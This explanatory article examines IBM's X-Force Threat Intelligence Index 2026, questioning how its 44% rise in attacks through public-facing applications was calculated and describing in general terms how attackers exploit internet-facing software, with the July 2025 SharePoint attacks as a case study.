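# IBM's 2026 finding of a 44% rise in attacks through internet-facing applications

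## What IBM published and what its terms mean

The American technology company IBM published its *X-Force Threat Intelligence Index 2026* ("the index") on 25 February 2026. This annual report on cyberattacks describes what IBM's security group, X-Force, saw during 2025. IBM writes it for its clients, security researchers, policy makers and the press. Other observers of the market publish similar surveys at about the same time of year, according to Computer Weekly's *Application exploitation back in vogue, says IBM cyber unit*. The index also advertises IBM's threat-detection and identity-management services at the end of its chapters. IBM therefore sells remedies for the problems it counts, though that doesn't make the numbers wrong.

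IBM describes X-Force as a team of hackers, responders, researchers and analysts. The hackers, known as X-Force Red, attack clients' systems with permission and report the weaknesses they find. The responders help clients prepare for, detect and recover from real break-ins. The researchers develop ways to detect and prevent attacks, and the analysts turn incoming data into advice.

At the top of its press release, IBM (2026) reported "a 44% increase in attacks that began with the exploitation of public-facing applications". Read literally, this means that for every 100 attacks in 2024 that began through a weakness in internet-facing software, X-Force saw 144 in 2025. This became the most common way in, accounting for 40% of incidents, compared with 32% for stolen credentials (passwords and other proofs of identity), according to Security Boulevard's *IBM X-Force Report Surfaces Increased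 Exploitation of Public-Facing Apps* (2026).

Security staff were used to attackers relying more on stolen credentials than on application exploits. Computer Weekly cites a popular saying that attackers don't hack the cloud, they log in. IBM introduced a podcast episode on the index, *Exploits of public-facing apps are surging. Why?*, by saying that stolen credentials had been the hacker's favourite for years.

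### An invented break-in

A public-facing application is one that can be reached from the open internet. For example, a furniture maker might run a file-transfer server so that suppliers in many places can send in technical drawings through an upload page that anyone with the address can load. MITRE's *Exploit Public-Facing Application* (2018), an entry in the American non-profit's catalogue of attackers' techniques, covers websites, databases, remote administration services and the devices at the edge of a company's network.

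The upload page should accept a file only from someone who has logged in, but the server software's developers forgot to include that check in one rarely used part of the program. The check is called authentication, which NIST, the US standards agency, defines as verifying the identity of a user, process or device. The missing check is a vulnerability. NIST's glossary entry *vulnerability* lists more than a dozen definitions, most of which describe a weakness in a system, or in the procedures and controls around it, that somebody could exploit. A flaw that becomes public normally gets a number in a shared list called CVE, so that the maker, its customers and, unavoidably, attackers can refer to the same flaw.

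An attacker finds the server and sends it a specially built request. The request uses the forgotten part of the server to put a small program in a folder from which the server runs programs. A second request starts the program, which lets the attacker give the server commands from a browser. The attacker doesn't need a password or an employee to click on anything. This method, or a script that automates it, is called an exploit.

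The attacker may then spend days looking around the firm's network, copying the customer database, encrypting the order system and demanding a ransom. When the firm calls in investigators, they trace the logs back to the first foothold and record the entry route, which the industry calls the "initial access vector". Here they record it as the exploitation of a public-facing application, and they put the ransom demand under a different heading. IBM's 44% rise concerns only the first step, whatever the attackers did once they were inside.

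The software might instead be sound, but the technician who installed it left the administration page open to the internet without a password. An attacker who finds the page can create an administrator account. This is a misconfiguration. No code is faulty, so there is no CVE number and no patch to install, and someone has to change the setting. The entry route is still the same, because MITRE's definition covers software bugs, temporary glitches and misconfigurations. IBM's *Cyberthreats in 2026* (2026), an article in which X-Force staff discuss the index, likewise lists deployment and configuration errors alongside vulnerabilities as the common reasons why attacks on internet-facing applications succeed.

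The attacker may instead log in as an employee. Suppose an employee's home computer is infected with an infostealer, malware that copies saved passwords and login tokens. The infostealer's operator sells the stolen data, and the buyer uses the employee's name and password to log in to the furniture maker's remote-access gateway. Every program works as intended. Investigators call this entry route valid accounts. MITRE's *Valid Accounts* (2017) explains that it is hard to spot because an intruder with legitimate access can choose not to use malware and tools that might reveal the intrusion.

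The two routes call for different defences. Requiring a second proof of identity at the gateway, such as a code on a phone, would probably have stopped the buyer of the stolen password. It would not have stopped the attacker who exploited the forgotten check on the upload page, because that attacker never had to log in. To prevent that attack, the firm needed to patch the software, put a filter in front of the server, or take the page off the open internet. Christopher Caridi, an analyst at X-Force, told IBM's in-house magazine that security chiefs have to treat patching and identity protection as parallel priorities.

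A small difference in how someone set up a server can change which route a break-in is counted under. If the technician had left the factory password on the administration page, instead of no password at all, an investigator who follows MITRE could file the break-in under valid accounts, because MITRE includes default passwords there. IBM's own figures have a category called "valid accounts (default)".

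### Where the figures come from

X-Force drew on several kinds of data for the index, which measure different things. Incident response cases are actual break-ins that clients called X-Force in to investigate. Penetration tests are authorised attacks by X-Force Red that show what an intruder could do to a client. Analysts also watch what criminals offer for sale on the dark web, the part of the internet that people can reach only with special software. Finally, X-Force tracks software vulnerabilities, nearly 40,000 of them in 2025, and a flaw can be in these records even if no one has ever used it in an attack.

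The 44% figure appears to be based on incident response cases. In the press release, IBM wrote only that X-Force "observed" the increase, but in a blog post, *2026 X-Force Threat Intelligence Index* (2026), IBM introduced the figure as a trend in its "2025 incident response and investigations data". The figures reported alongside it also suggest this source. IBM took its ranking of industries from incident response engagements and its regional shares from incident response cases, and in a release for Europe, IBM (2026) wrote of attacks that X-Force had investigated. IBM does not explain what "investigations" adds to "incident response".

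If that reading is right, the figure describes break-ins that got far enough for someone to notice and call IBM for help. It mostly leaves out attempts that failed early and victims who called another firm or no one.

IBM's figures come from different sources, which are easy to confuse. IBM also reports that 56% of the vulnerabilities it tracked need no authentication to exploit, but this doesn't mean that 56% of break-ins used such a flaw. Misconfigured access controls were the most common entry point in the penetration tests, where IBM's own staff acted as the intruders.

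### The other headline figures

IBM counted 49% more active ransomware groups than in 2024. It also found that major supply-chain compromises, in which attackers reach victims through a supplier's software, service or access, had nearly quadrupled since 2020. North America replaced Asia-Pacific as the most attacked region. Its share of cases rose from 24% to 29%, while Asia-Pacific's fell from 34% to 27%.

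Manufacturing was the most attacked industry for the fifth year in a row, barely ahead of finance and insurance. The year before, their shares of attacks were 26% and 23%. For most industries, IBM also gives the share of attacks that began with a public-facing application.

| Industry | Share of incidents in 2025 | Share that began with a public-facing application |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 27.7% | 32% |
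| Finance and insurance | 27% | 36% |
| Professional, business and consumer services | 9% | 33% |
| Energy | 8% | 50% |
| Transportation | 8% | 50% |
| Retail | 6% | 43% |
| Wholesale | 6% | none reported |
| Healthcare | 4% | 100% |
| Government | 3% | none reported |

IBM gives no case counts for these percentages, and the lower rows probably rest on very few break-ins. In healthcare, every attack with a recorded entry route came through a public-facing application. In government, half came through valid accounts and half through phishing (messages that trick people into giving something away). Such round percentages are typical of a handful of cases. Wholesale rose sixfold in a single year, and all of its incidents were in North America. That could reflect a wave of attacks on wholesalers or a few new cases added to a small total. The top two rows are more reliable, and in both of them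 public-facing applications were the leading entry route.

One of the headline figures, on ChatGPT logins, is easy to misread. In 2025 X-Force saw more than 300,000 logins for OpenAI's chatbot on sale on the dark web, mostly stolen by infostealers. In the press release, IBM took this as a sign that AI services now carry the same credential risk as other business software. Someone who gets into such an account could copy sensitive data or manipulate the chatbot's output. In the index's highlights, however, IBM adds that none of the posted credentials was still valid, and that they matched infections and leaked collections from 2024 and earlier. IBM omits this caveat from both the press release and the web page that introduces the index.

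IBM argues that the expired logins still matter because their consistent link to infostealers suggests poor handling of credentials in general. It adds in the blog post that people reuse passwords, so a login stolen from a personal chatbot account may also give access to work systems. That concern is fair, but the figure counts thefts from people who use AI and doesn't show whether attackers use AI to break in.

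### Two claims about AI

On the attackers' own use of AI, IBM makes one claim about speed and another about skill.

In the press release, Mark Hughes, who leads IBM's cybersecurity services, said, "Attackers aren't reinventing playbooks, they're speeding them up with AI." IBM links this directly to the 44% rise, which it attributes largely to missing authentication controls and "AI-enabled vulnerability discovery", meaning attackers' use of AI to find weak points. In the index's executive summary, IBM writes more broadly that AI has dramatically increased the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks, and that attackers use it to make decisions sooner, deceive more people at once and adjust their attacks as they go.

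IBM claims that AI lets less skilled people carry out attacks that used to take expertise. In the executive summary, this is mainly a forecast. IBM expects the barrier to entry to shrink further as multimodal models (AI systems that handle images or sound as well as text) mature. Lower-skilled people could then automate scouting a target, moving from an ordinary account to an administrator's, and spreading from one machine to the next. In a release for Canada on the same day, IBM (2026) said that advances in AI already enable less-skilled attackers to run sophisticated campaigns that only advanced groups could manage before. The advances IBM lists there are quicker decisions, phishing on a larger scale and the manipulation of digital identities, but not breaking into public-facing applications.

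## How the 44% figure is made and what it measures

IBM uses the 44% rise to support its claim that AI is speeding up attackers. The figure is most likely the increase in the number of break-ins that X-Force investigated and traced to a public-facing application. Their share of X-Force's cases rose from 30% to 40%, an increase of one third. IBM's percentages suggest that X-Force handled only about 160 cases in 2025, few enough that chance could account for part of the change.

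### From a break-in to a percentage

IBM doesn't explain how it counts cases, but the labels in its charts suggest roughly this process. Investigators trace a break-in, such as the furniture maker's, to its entry route and label that route with a code from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, where T1190 means exploiting a public-facing application. At the end of the year, analysts count the cases under each code and compare the totals with the previous year's.

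In the previous edition, IBM (2025) charted entry routes by ATT&CK code and noted that the percentages were based on the number of incident response engagements. Besides T1190, the chart included codes for valid accounts, phishing, external remote services (such as remote-access gateways), drive-by compromise (a website that infects its visitors) and removable media such as USB sticks. IBM uses the same names in the 2026 index.

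Choosing a code takes judgement. An attacker who types a stolen password into a remote-access gateway has used both a valid account and an external remote service. If the attacker instead exploits a flaw in the gateway's software, the case belongs under T1190. Sometimes the logs are gone and nobody can establish how the attacker got in. IBM doesn't explain whether it includes such cases in the total it uses to calculate its percentages.

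IBM's press release gives the 40% figure for "vulnerability exploitation", while Security Boulevard gives it for public-facing applications. IBM seems to treat the two terms as interchangeable. The categories overlap, but T1190 also covers misconfigurations in software that has no flaw, and vulnerabilities also include flaws in software that isn't public-facing, such as an employee's web browser.

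### Why 30% and 40% don't give 44%

IBM put public-facing applications at 30% of cases for 2024 and, a year later, at 40% for 2025. That is a rise of 10 percentage points, or 33% in relative terms (40 ÷ 30 = 1.33). Rounding can't explain the 44% figure, because even true shares of 29.5% and 40.5% would give a rise of only 37%.

The figures are consistent if the 44% is a rise in the number of cases. As an invented example, suppose X-Force traced 18 of 60 cases to public-facing applications in one year and 26 of 65 in the next. The share would rise from 30% to 40%, and the number of cases would rise by 44% (26 ÷ 18 = 1.44). The count rises faster than the share because X-Force had more cases overall. IBM's percentages imply that its total caseload grew by a factor of 1.44 ÷ 1.333 = 1.08, or about 8%. Allowing for rounding, the growth was between 5% and 12%, which is unremarkable for a security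 firm.

The 44% could instead be a rise in the share. The share for 2024 would then be 40 ÷ 1.44 = 27.8%, which doesn't match the published 30%. IBM would have had to revise the 2024 figure after publishing it, perhaps because investigators identified some entry routes late, but it doesn't mention a revision.

IBM's wording also favours a count, since the press release, read literally, describes a number of attacks. The 49% rise in ransomware groups is clearly a count, from 73 in 2024 to 109 in 2025, according to the index's highlights. Where a region's share changed, IBM gives both shares instead of a percentage rise. In a blog post, IBM more loosely calls exploitation the most common entry route, "up 44% from the previous year", which could mean a rise in either the count or the share. The 44% is probably a count, but IBM has not confirmed this.

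The choice between a count and a share matters because a count depends on how much work X-Force had. If IBM doubled its number of clients and nothing else changed, its count of every kind of break-in would roughly double, even though no client would be in more danger. The share is less sensitive to the size of the business, so its rise from 30% to 40% is the better measure of whether attackers' habits changed between 2024 and 2025.

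Valid accounts rose from 30% of cases to 32%, and if the caseload grew by 8%, the number of such cases rose by about 15%. All routes other than valid accounts and internet-facing applications, phishing included, fell from 40% of cases to 28%, or by about a quarter in number. The data therefore don't show attackers giving up stolen passwords in favour of software flaws, since both routes grew. This assumes that IBM assigns one route to each case and calculates all the shares from the same total.

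### How many cases X-Force probably had

IBM doesn't state how many cases its percentages are based on, but the percentages give some indication. In its chapter on industries, IBM reports that 57% of healthcare cases were in North America and 14% each in Asia-Pacific, Europe and Latin America. The smallest total that gives this split is seven cases, with four in North America and one in each of the other regions. The government split was 80% to 20%, which fits five cases divided four to one.

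The same method works for five more industries, and a total of 159 cases reproduces the published share of all seven.

| Industry | Smallest number of cases that fits the regional split | As a share of 159 | Share IBM published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 44 | 27.7% | 27.7% |
| Finance and insurance | 43 | 27.0% | 27% |
| Professional, business and consumer services | 14 | 8.8% | 9% |
| Transportation | 12 | 7.5% | 8% |
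| Retail | 10 | 6.3% | 6% |
| Healthcare | 7 | 4.4% | 4% |
| Government | 5 | 3.1% | 3% |

IBM's release for Europe allows a partial check. In it, finance makes up 39% of European cases, services 18% and retail 13%, which fits 15, 7 and 5 cases out of 38. The industry chapter leads to the same counts, since 35% of 43 finance cases is 15, half of 14 service cases is 7, and half of 10 retail cases is 5.

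The energy figures don't fit a total of 159. IBM gives energy 8% of incidents, which would be 12 or 13 cases, and neither number can produce the regional split IBM published for it. IBM may have misprinted a figure or counted some cases differently, so 159 is best read as "roughly 160". That total is reconstructed from rounded figures, and the true one could be a multiple of it if every split happened to divide evenly, though that would be quite a coincidence.

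The entry-route percentages must come from even fewer cases. Five government cases can't split evenly between valid accounts and phishing, 14 services cases can't split equally among three routes, and retail's percentages fit seven cases but not ten. The simplest explanation is that investigators couldn't establish the entry route in every case and IBM left out the unknowns. The smallest case counts that fit each industry's percentages add up to 56, and the largest add up to about 150, so the headline 40% may represent between about 20 and 60 break-ins.

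### How much of the rise could be luck

X-Force knows how many cases it handled, so there is no sampling error if the figure is used only to describe those cases. Sampling error arises when someone uses them as evidence about attackers in general. Even if attackers behaved identically in both years, X-Force would get a somewhat different mix of victims each year by chance.

A standard way to judge a difference between two shares is to divide it by the amount by which such differences typically vary through chance. With the same number of cases, n, in each year, and an average share of 35%, the calculation is:

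z = (0.40 − 0.30) ÷ √(2 × 0.35 × 0.65 ÷ n)

Statisticians usually want z to be about 2 or more before they rule out chance. With 100 cases a year, the typical variation is 6.7 percentage points, so a 10-point rise gives a z of 1.5. With 500 cases, the typical variation drops to 3 points and z rises to 3.3.

| Assumed cases a year with a known entry route | z | How often chance alone gives a gap of 10 points or more | 95% range for the true change |
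|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.1 | 1 time in 4 | −7 to +27 points |
| 100 | 1.5 | 1 time in 7 | −3 to +23 points |
| 150 | 1.8 | 1 time in 14 | −1 to +21 points |
| 500 | 3.3 | about 1 time in 1,000 | +4 to +16 points |

If the reconstruction above is right, one of the first three rows applies. A real rise is still the best single guess, but its size is uncertain, and there may have been no underlying change that year. The 44% figure is just as uncertain. If X-Force had 45 such cases in one year and 65 in the next, a rise of 44%, the 95% range would run from no rise to slightly more than a doubling.

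Computer Weekly wrote that exploitation outpaced credential abuse "by a significant margin". The margin was 8 points (40% against 32%), which with 150 cases gives a z-score of about 1.2. A reasonably secure lead would require more than 400 cases. Unit 42, the counterpart to X-Force at the security company Palo Alto Networks, did have that many, covering more than 750 in its 2026 report, according to Help Net Security's *One stolen credential is all it takes to compromise everything* (2026).

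These calculations also understate the uncertainty, because they treat every break-in as independent. A flaw in one popular file-transfer product can let attackers into many companies in the same week. If ten of those companies are IBM clients, X-Force gets ten cases with a single cause. One or two such waves in 2025, or the lack of one in 2024, could move the share by several points.

### Whose break-ins X-Force sees

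More cases would reduce random error, but they wouldn't make IBM's clients typical. A small firm with no security budget is unlikely to call IBM. Intruders who log in with real passwords are hard to spot, so X-Force probably undercounts them relative to break-ins that leave obvious damage. The true gap between exploitation and valid accounts may therefore be narrower than 8 points, or may not exist.

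A bias that stays the same every year distorts the level of attacks but not the trend, so the greater concern for the 44% is a change in who IBM's clients are. North America's share of cases rose from 24% to 29%, while Asia-Pacific's fell from 34% to 27%. Ryan Anschutz, who leads X-Force's incident response in North America, attributed this shift to attackers' choices in an interview with IBM's in-house magazine. He argued that North American companies are highly connected and lucrative, and that defences in parts of Asia-Pacific have improved. Those explanations are reasonable, but the same shift would also appear if IBM had won more business in North America.

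The regional shift could have produced only a little of the rise in exploitation. Suppose exploitation accounted for 50% of cases in North America, 30% in Asia-Pacific and 40% everywhere else, in both years. The change in the regional mix would then raise the overall share by 1.2 points. Even if every case outside Asia-Pacific began with exploitation and none inside it did, the shift would add 7 points, less than the 10 that IBM found. North America's larger share of cases may even have lowered exploitation's overall share, if X-Force's cases there fit Anschutz's description. Anschutz said that attackers in North America don't need unknown software flaws, because "they just need valid credentials and a little bit of patience".

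Some changes in the mix of industries also tended to reduce the rise. Wholesale and finance both grew as a share of incidents, and both had less exploitation than the overall 40%. The known shifts in region and industry therefore explain little of the increase. IBM's figures don't show other changes in the client base, such as company size or contract type, so nobody outside IBM can correct for them.

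### Stolen logins with an unknown origin

Phishing and valid accounts have separate percentages, but an attack counted under valid accounts may have begun with phishing. Suppose an employee of the furniture maker types a password into a fake login page in March. A criminal sells the password, and the buyer logs in with it in June. Investigators who start from the June break-in find that the attacker used a valid account. They may be unable to find the phishing message, which could have gone to a private email address.

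IBM acknowledges this problem in the 2025 edition, where it calls tracing stolen credentials to their origin almost impossible. It adds that many cases counted under valid accounts probably began with phishing or an infostealer, which the entry-route statistics can't reflect. Phishing's share fell from 46% in 2022 to 29% in 2023 and 25% in 2024. Part of that fall may be due to a change in what investigators could see, as criminals moved from emailing malware, which security software often catches, to collecting passwords for later use.

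This affects the ranking more than the 44%. A case in which someone exploited the upload page belongs under T1190 however investigators classify the stolen passwords. But whether exploitation is now the leading entry route depends on how IBM groups the other routes. If IBM had combined valid accounts and phishing into one category for attacks that rely on getting hold of someone's login or trust, that category would have made up 55% of cases in 2024, compared with 30% for exploitation. For 2025, adding even a modest share for phishing to the 32% for valid accounts would probably bring the combined category level with exploitation or put it ahead.

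In retail, the ranking of entry routes depends on how IBM groups them. IBM names exploitation as the main route, at 43%, and lists cloud, local and default accounts separately, at 14% each. All three are kinds of valid account, and together they make up three cases in seven, or 43%, the same share as exploitation.

### Whether exploitation had led before

Exploitation ranked first in the 2026 index, as it had in the edition covering 2020. In that earlier edition, scanning for and exploiting vulnerabilities made up 35% of cases, narrowly ahead of phishing. That category is close to T1190 but not identical. By 2022 phishing had grown to 46%. In 2023 it dropped sharply and the use of valid accounts rose, which left the three main routes almost level.

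| Year covered | Public-facing applications | Valid accounts | Phishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 30% | about 30% | 29% |
| 2024 | 30% | 30% | 25% |
| 2025 | 40% | 32% | at most 28% |

The figures for 2023 rely partly on CyberScoop's *Attackers stick with effective intrusion points, valid credentials and exploits*, which reported that the top methods had the same breakdown two years in a row. The upper limit for phishing in 2025 is the share left after subtracting the other two routes.

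In IBM's data, exploitation and stolen logins tied in 2024, and exploitation led by 8 points in 2025. Computer Weekly called the 2025 result a reversal of a long-standing trend, but stolen logins had shared first place for only about two years. IBM's own emphasis also made the change look larger than it was. In the 2025 edition, which covered the year of the tie, Mark Hughes said that criminals were "most often breaking in without breaking anything", meaning that they used stolen identities. A year later IBM emphasized exploitation, so a reader who followed only the headlines would have thought that one method had overtaken the other.

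The 2025 share is still 10 points above 2023 and 2024 and 5 points above 2020. A second year at around 40% would make luck a much less likely explanation.

### What the press made of it

The 44% figure is for T1190, a category that covers how an attacker got in, whatever tools they used to find the weakness. A break-in by someone who read about a flaw on a forum counts the same as one by someone who had an AI system search for it. The most consequential misreading is that AI attacks rose by 44%. Intelligibberish's *IBM X-Force 2026* (2026) has "AI-Driven Attacks Surge 44%" in its headline, and TechIntelPro ran a similar one. IBM's press release makes the mistake easy, because its title begins with the escalation of AI-driven attacks and its first figure is the 44%. IBM does name AI as one cause of the rise, but that is a separate claim and needs its own evidence. An investigator can often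 recover the request used to break into a server, but the server's logs won't normally show how the attacker came up with it.

X-Force counts cases, and a case is a break-in at a client, however many applications it involves. An attacker who gets into the furniture maker through the upload page and then takes over two of its websites has breached three applications in one case. If a supplier runs a single application for twenty companies, a breach of it could produce twenty cases. The number of applications breached could therefore have risen by much more or much less than 44%, although the industry analyst DeCarlo (2026), in *IBM X-Force Threat Index 2026*, wrote that it had risen by 44%.

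IBM's 44% figure comes from incident response cases, which can't measure attempted attacks. Some coverage suggests that attackers tried 44% more often. TechRadar's *Hackers are harnessing AI to exploit security flaws faster than ever* describes a 44% rise in attacks "on" public-facing apps, and Hacklido's *AI "Speed-Running" the Breach* (2026) refers to attacks "targeting" them. Automated programs constantly probe internet-facing servers, and nearly all of those probes fail without anyone calling an investigator. Break-ins could rise by 44% with no increase in attempts if attackers chose better targets or companies patched more slowly. If defences held, break-ins could also stay level while attempts doubled. To measure attempts, IBM would need data from firewalls or decoy servers.

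Regional coverage has presented shares of IBM's cases as shares of all cyberattacks. Valverde (2026) did this in the headline *Latin America Receives 9% of All Cyberattacks*. IBM did it too, writing in its release for Europe that a quarter of all cyberattacks targeted the continent, just after a sentence that correctly limits the claim to attacks X-Force investigated. Valverde also reported that four entry routes in Latin America each had a "25% effectiveness rate", which would mean that one attempt in four succeeds. The 25% is almost certainly each route's share of the region's cases, and as few as four break-ins could produce it.

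## How attackers get in through internet-facing applications

An attack through an internet-facing application usually has five stages. The attacker finds exposed systems, identifies a weakness in one, breaks in, secures a way to return, and steals data or demands money. The weakness may be a software flaw that anyone can exploit without logging in, a known flaw that the owner hasn't patched, or a wrong setting. These can overlap, since a flaw that needs no login may also have had a patch available for months.

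### From a scan to a ransom demand

Many attackers start without a particular victim in mind. They run programs that contact one internet address after another and record which software responds and, often, its version. Defenders can use the same kind of scan. Eye Security's *From SOC Alert Triage to SharePoint Mass Exploitation* (2025) describes how the Dutch security company scanned more than 23,000 servers running SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, to look for victims of an attack.

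Using rare software offers little protection. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on exploited flaws, runs decoy systems that record attacks. Its *Exploit Intelligence Report 2026* (Condon, Baines and Black, 2026) describes a flaw in a call-centre program that attackers tried to use against the decoys more than 400 times, although only about 200 real systems running the program were reachable from the internet.

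An attacker can find a weakness by comparing the software and its version with public lists of flaws, or by testing whether someone left an administration page open. Instructions for exploiting a flaw are often public too. By VulnCheck's count, exploit code or details existed by the end of 2025 for 26% of the flaws assigned an identifier that year. Finding an unknown flaw takes more skill and time, although attackers increasingly use AI for it, according to Security Boulevard.

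Depending on the weakness, an attacker may gain an administrator account, a copy of the files or the ability to run commands on the server. Mark Hughes of IBM said that flaws that can be exploited without a login let attackers "bypass humans and move straight from scanning to impact".

The attacker then needs another way in because the firm may repair the flaw. One method is a web shell, a remote-control page planted on the server, like the small program in the furniture maker's upload folder. X-Force found malware in 41% of its 2025 cases, and 18% of those malware cases involved a web shell. That is about 7% of all cases, or roughly a dozen break-ins if X-Force handled about 160. Ransomware also appeared in 18% of the malware cases, and infostealers and backdoors (hidden ways back into a system) in 10% each.

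In 28% of cases, X-Force saw intruders misuse legitimate tools, such as programs technicians use to manage computers remotely. Security software is less likely to block these tools. IBM doesn't break down either figure by entry route, so both cover intruders in general, including those who logged in with stolen passwords.

The last stage is theft or extortion. In its release for Europe, IBM listed credential theft as the most common impact, at 40%, followed by data leaks at 27% and data theft at 13%. Those percentages could come from as few as 15 cases, so the order could easily change from year to year. They do suggest that break-ins through one of the two leading entry routes can lead to break-ins through the other. An attacker who gets in through a software flaw can collect passwords, and a later break-in using those passwords would be classified under valid accounts.

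Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) describes how a group Microsoft calls Storm-2603 deployed ransomware. After breaking into a SharePoint server, the group checked what rights it had, disabled Microsoft's antivirus protection and planted a web shell. It also set up scheduled tasks, so deleting the web shell alone would not have locked the group out. It then collected passwords from the server's memory, moved to other machines with remote administration tools, and spread ransomware through the system the victim used to distribute settings to its computers.

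Storm-2603 needed the software flaw only to get in, so better control of accounts and administrator rights might still have contained the damage. Christopher Caridi of X-Force told IBM's in-house magazine that identity controls help limit the impact of a successful exploit.

### The SharePoint attacks of July 2025

The attacks affected only organisations that run SharePoint on their own servers, not those that rent it as a cloud service, according to Microsoft's *Customer guidance for SharePoint vulnerability CVE-2025-53770* (2025). They relied on two flaws that researchers had demonstrated at a hacking contest in Berlin in May. One let an attacker get past the login, and the other let the attacker run commands on the server. CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, tracked the attacks in a public alert, *Microsoft Releases Guidance on Exploitation of SharePoint Vulnerabilities*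 (2025), which it kept updating into August.

| Date in 2025 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7 July | Earliest known attempts to use the flaws | Microsoft |
| 8 July | Microsoft releases patches for both flaws | Condon and colleagues |
| 17 July | A small wave of attacks, probably a test | Eye Security |
| 18 July | First large wave | Eye Security |
| 18 July | Storm-2603 begins to deploy ransomware | Microsoft |
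| 19 July | Another wave | Eye Security |
| 19 July | Microsoft warns customers that the July patches fixed the problem only partly | Microsoft |
| 20 July | CISA publishes its alert | CISA |
| 21 July | Microsoft publishes updates for SharePoint 2016, after those for newer versions | Microsoft |
| 22 July | CISA corrects its account of which flaws the attackers used | CISA |
| 6 August | CISA publishes an analysis of six malicious files | CISA |

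Customers had ten days between the first patches and the first large wave of attacks. *ToolShell exploitation threat report*, from the security company Rapid7, also dates the sharp increase in attempts to 17 July. Once the attacks were public, CISA gave federal civilian agencies one day to patch, The Record reported.

Eye Security scanned SharePoint servers from 18 to 23 July and found 396 compromised systems at at least 145 organisations in 41 countries, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Tops Hit List as 396 SharePoint Systems Compromised Globally*. X-Force probably handled only slightly more than 145 cases in all of 2025. Attacks on this scale could have changed IBM's percentages, but IBM doesn't report how many of its cases involved SharePoint.

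Whether prompt patching would have protected these organisations depends on which flaws the attackers used. Microsoft's later updates blocked two ways around the July patches, each of which got its own CVE number. Eye Security first reported that attackers were using a "zero-day", a previously unknown flaw. It withdrew that claim on 29 July because the July waves seemed to have relied on the two original flaws, which already had a patch. CISA's correction of 22 July supports this. But Condon and colleagues wrote that the two later flaws came to light amid active exploitation.

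The corrections are more convincing for the July waves, since CISA and Eye Security both revisited this question. If they are right, a server with the 8 July patch should have withstood those waves. The patch came too late for the attempts of 7 July and may not have been enough later on. By the end of the year, VulnCheck had linked one of the later flaws to ten attackers or groups and about six families of ransomware.

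Installing a patch also didn't remove an intruder who had already got in. The attackers copied secret keys that the server uses to check whether data is genuine, and they could use those keys to return after the patch. Microsoft therefore told customers to replace the keys and restart the web server. CISA also advised customers to search for planted files, because some would load again after a restart.

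In the first case, Eye Security's analysts initially suspected that someone had logged in with a stolen password, but changed their minds when they found no successful login in the records. If they had kept their first theory, a break-in through a software flaw would have been recorded under "valid accounts".

### Flaws that need no login

Some of these flaws arise because a developer forgot a login check, as on the furniture maker's upload page. Others are in parts of the program that strangers have to be able to reach, such as a login page or an online shop's search box. These parts must accept input from people who haven't logged in, so developers can't protect them with a login check and have to make the code itself safe.

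The permanent fix is for the software's maker to release a patch and for customers to install it. Until then, a firm can take the application off the open internet or put it behind a gateway that requires a login. Microsoft recommended both as stopgaps for customers who couldn't turn on its malware scanning on their SharePoint servers.

These flaws often stay open because a firm doesn't know it has them. A critical flaw in React Server Components, a set of building blocks for websites, became public in early December 2025. Next.js, a popular tool for making websites, included the faulty part by default, so a company could be exposed without having chosen to use it. VulnCheck published its first warning on 3 December. Its decoys had recorded attacks by 5 December and more than 26,000 attempts by late January.

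Sometimes attackers exploit a flaw before the software's maker knows about it. Of the 39 flaws catalogued in 2025 that VulnCheck linked to ransomware, 56% were discovered because criminals were already using them. No patch exists at that point, so the main protections are having fewer applications on the open internet and noticing intruders quickly.

Austin Zeizel of X-Force told IBM's magazine that many organisations also fail to prioritise the flaws that are easiest to exploit in practice. A firm that patches strictly by severity score may work on a dangerous flaw deep inside its network while leaving a less severe one unpatched on its public website.

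### Known flaws that nobody has patched

In some attacks, the software's maker has released a patch, but the customer hasn't installed it. VulnCheck found 884 flaws for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared in 2025. Many had been public for a long time.

| Time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited before publication or on the same day | 256 | 29% |
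| 1 to 31 days | 80 | 9% |
| 32 days to 1 year | 228 | 26% |
| More than 1 year | 320 | 36% |

For 62% of these flaws, defenders had more than a month before the first known attack. This figure probably overstates how long attackers took, because some will have used a flaw before anyone noticed. The table also leaves out flaws that attackers first exploited before 2025, even if they kept using them that year.

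The share exploited by the day of publication rose from 23.6% in 2024 to 29% in 2025. Not all of these were zero-days, because a maker sometimes warns its customers first and attacks follow before the CVE entry appears, as VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity explained in Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*. The share fell back to 23.4% in the first half of 2026, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), so the 2025 figure may have been partly a fluctuation.

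Firms leave known flaws open partly because there are so many. *Patch, track, repeat*, from Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, counted 132 new flaws a day in 2025. Installing a patch may also mean testing it and taking offline a system that customers or suppliers need. Old software may have no patch. CISA advised owners of SharePoint 2013 and earlier versions, which Microsoft no longer supports, to disconnect them from the internet.

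The workload is much smaller if a firm starts with the flaws that attackers are known to use. CISA keeps a public catalogue of these flaws and added 241 in 2025, fewer than five a week. Most firms run only some of the affected products. Cisco Talos found that 39% of the additions had CVE numbers from 2024 or earlier. VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws is longer because it draws on more than a hundred sources.

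A firm can also start with the types of system that attackers favour. Devices at the edge of a network, such as remote-access gateways, accounted for 191 of the 884 flaws on VulnCheck's list. Another 163 were in content management systems, which people use to edit websites. Together these two groups make up 40% of the list, and both kinds of system usually face the internet.

### Misconfigurations

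A misconfiguration usually begins with an ordinary decision. A technician opens an administration page to the internet to fix something from home, keeps the factory settings to save time, or gives a supplier access to every folder because picking out the right ones would take hours. The software works as designed and the business runs normally, so nobody goes back to correct the configuration.

The remedy is to correct the setting and check regularly that it stays correct. That requires a list of the firm's systems and an agreed standard for how to set each one up. In July 2026, for example, when attackers were exploiting three newer SharePoint flaws, CISA (2026) told organisations to block outside access to SharePoint's administration site and not to expose the servers directly to the internet unless they had to.

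A wrong setting can go unfixed for years because there is no CVE number or patch to prompt a repair. Zeizel's other reasons were that many companies' systems have become too complex to oversee by hand and that firms often install security tools without managing them properly.

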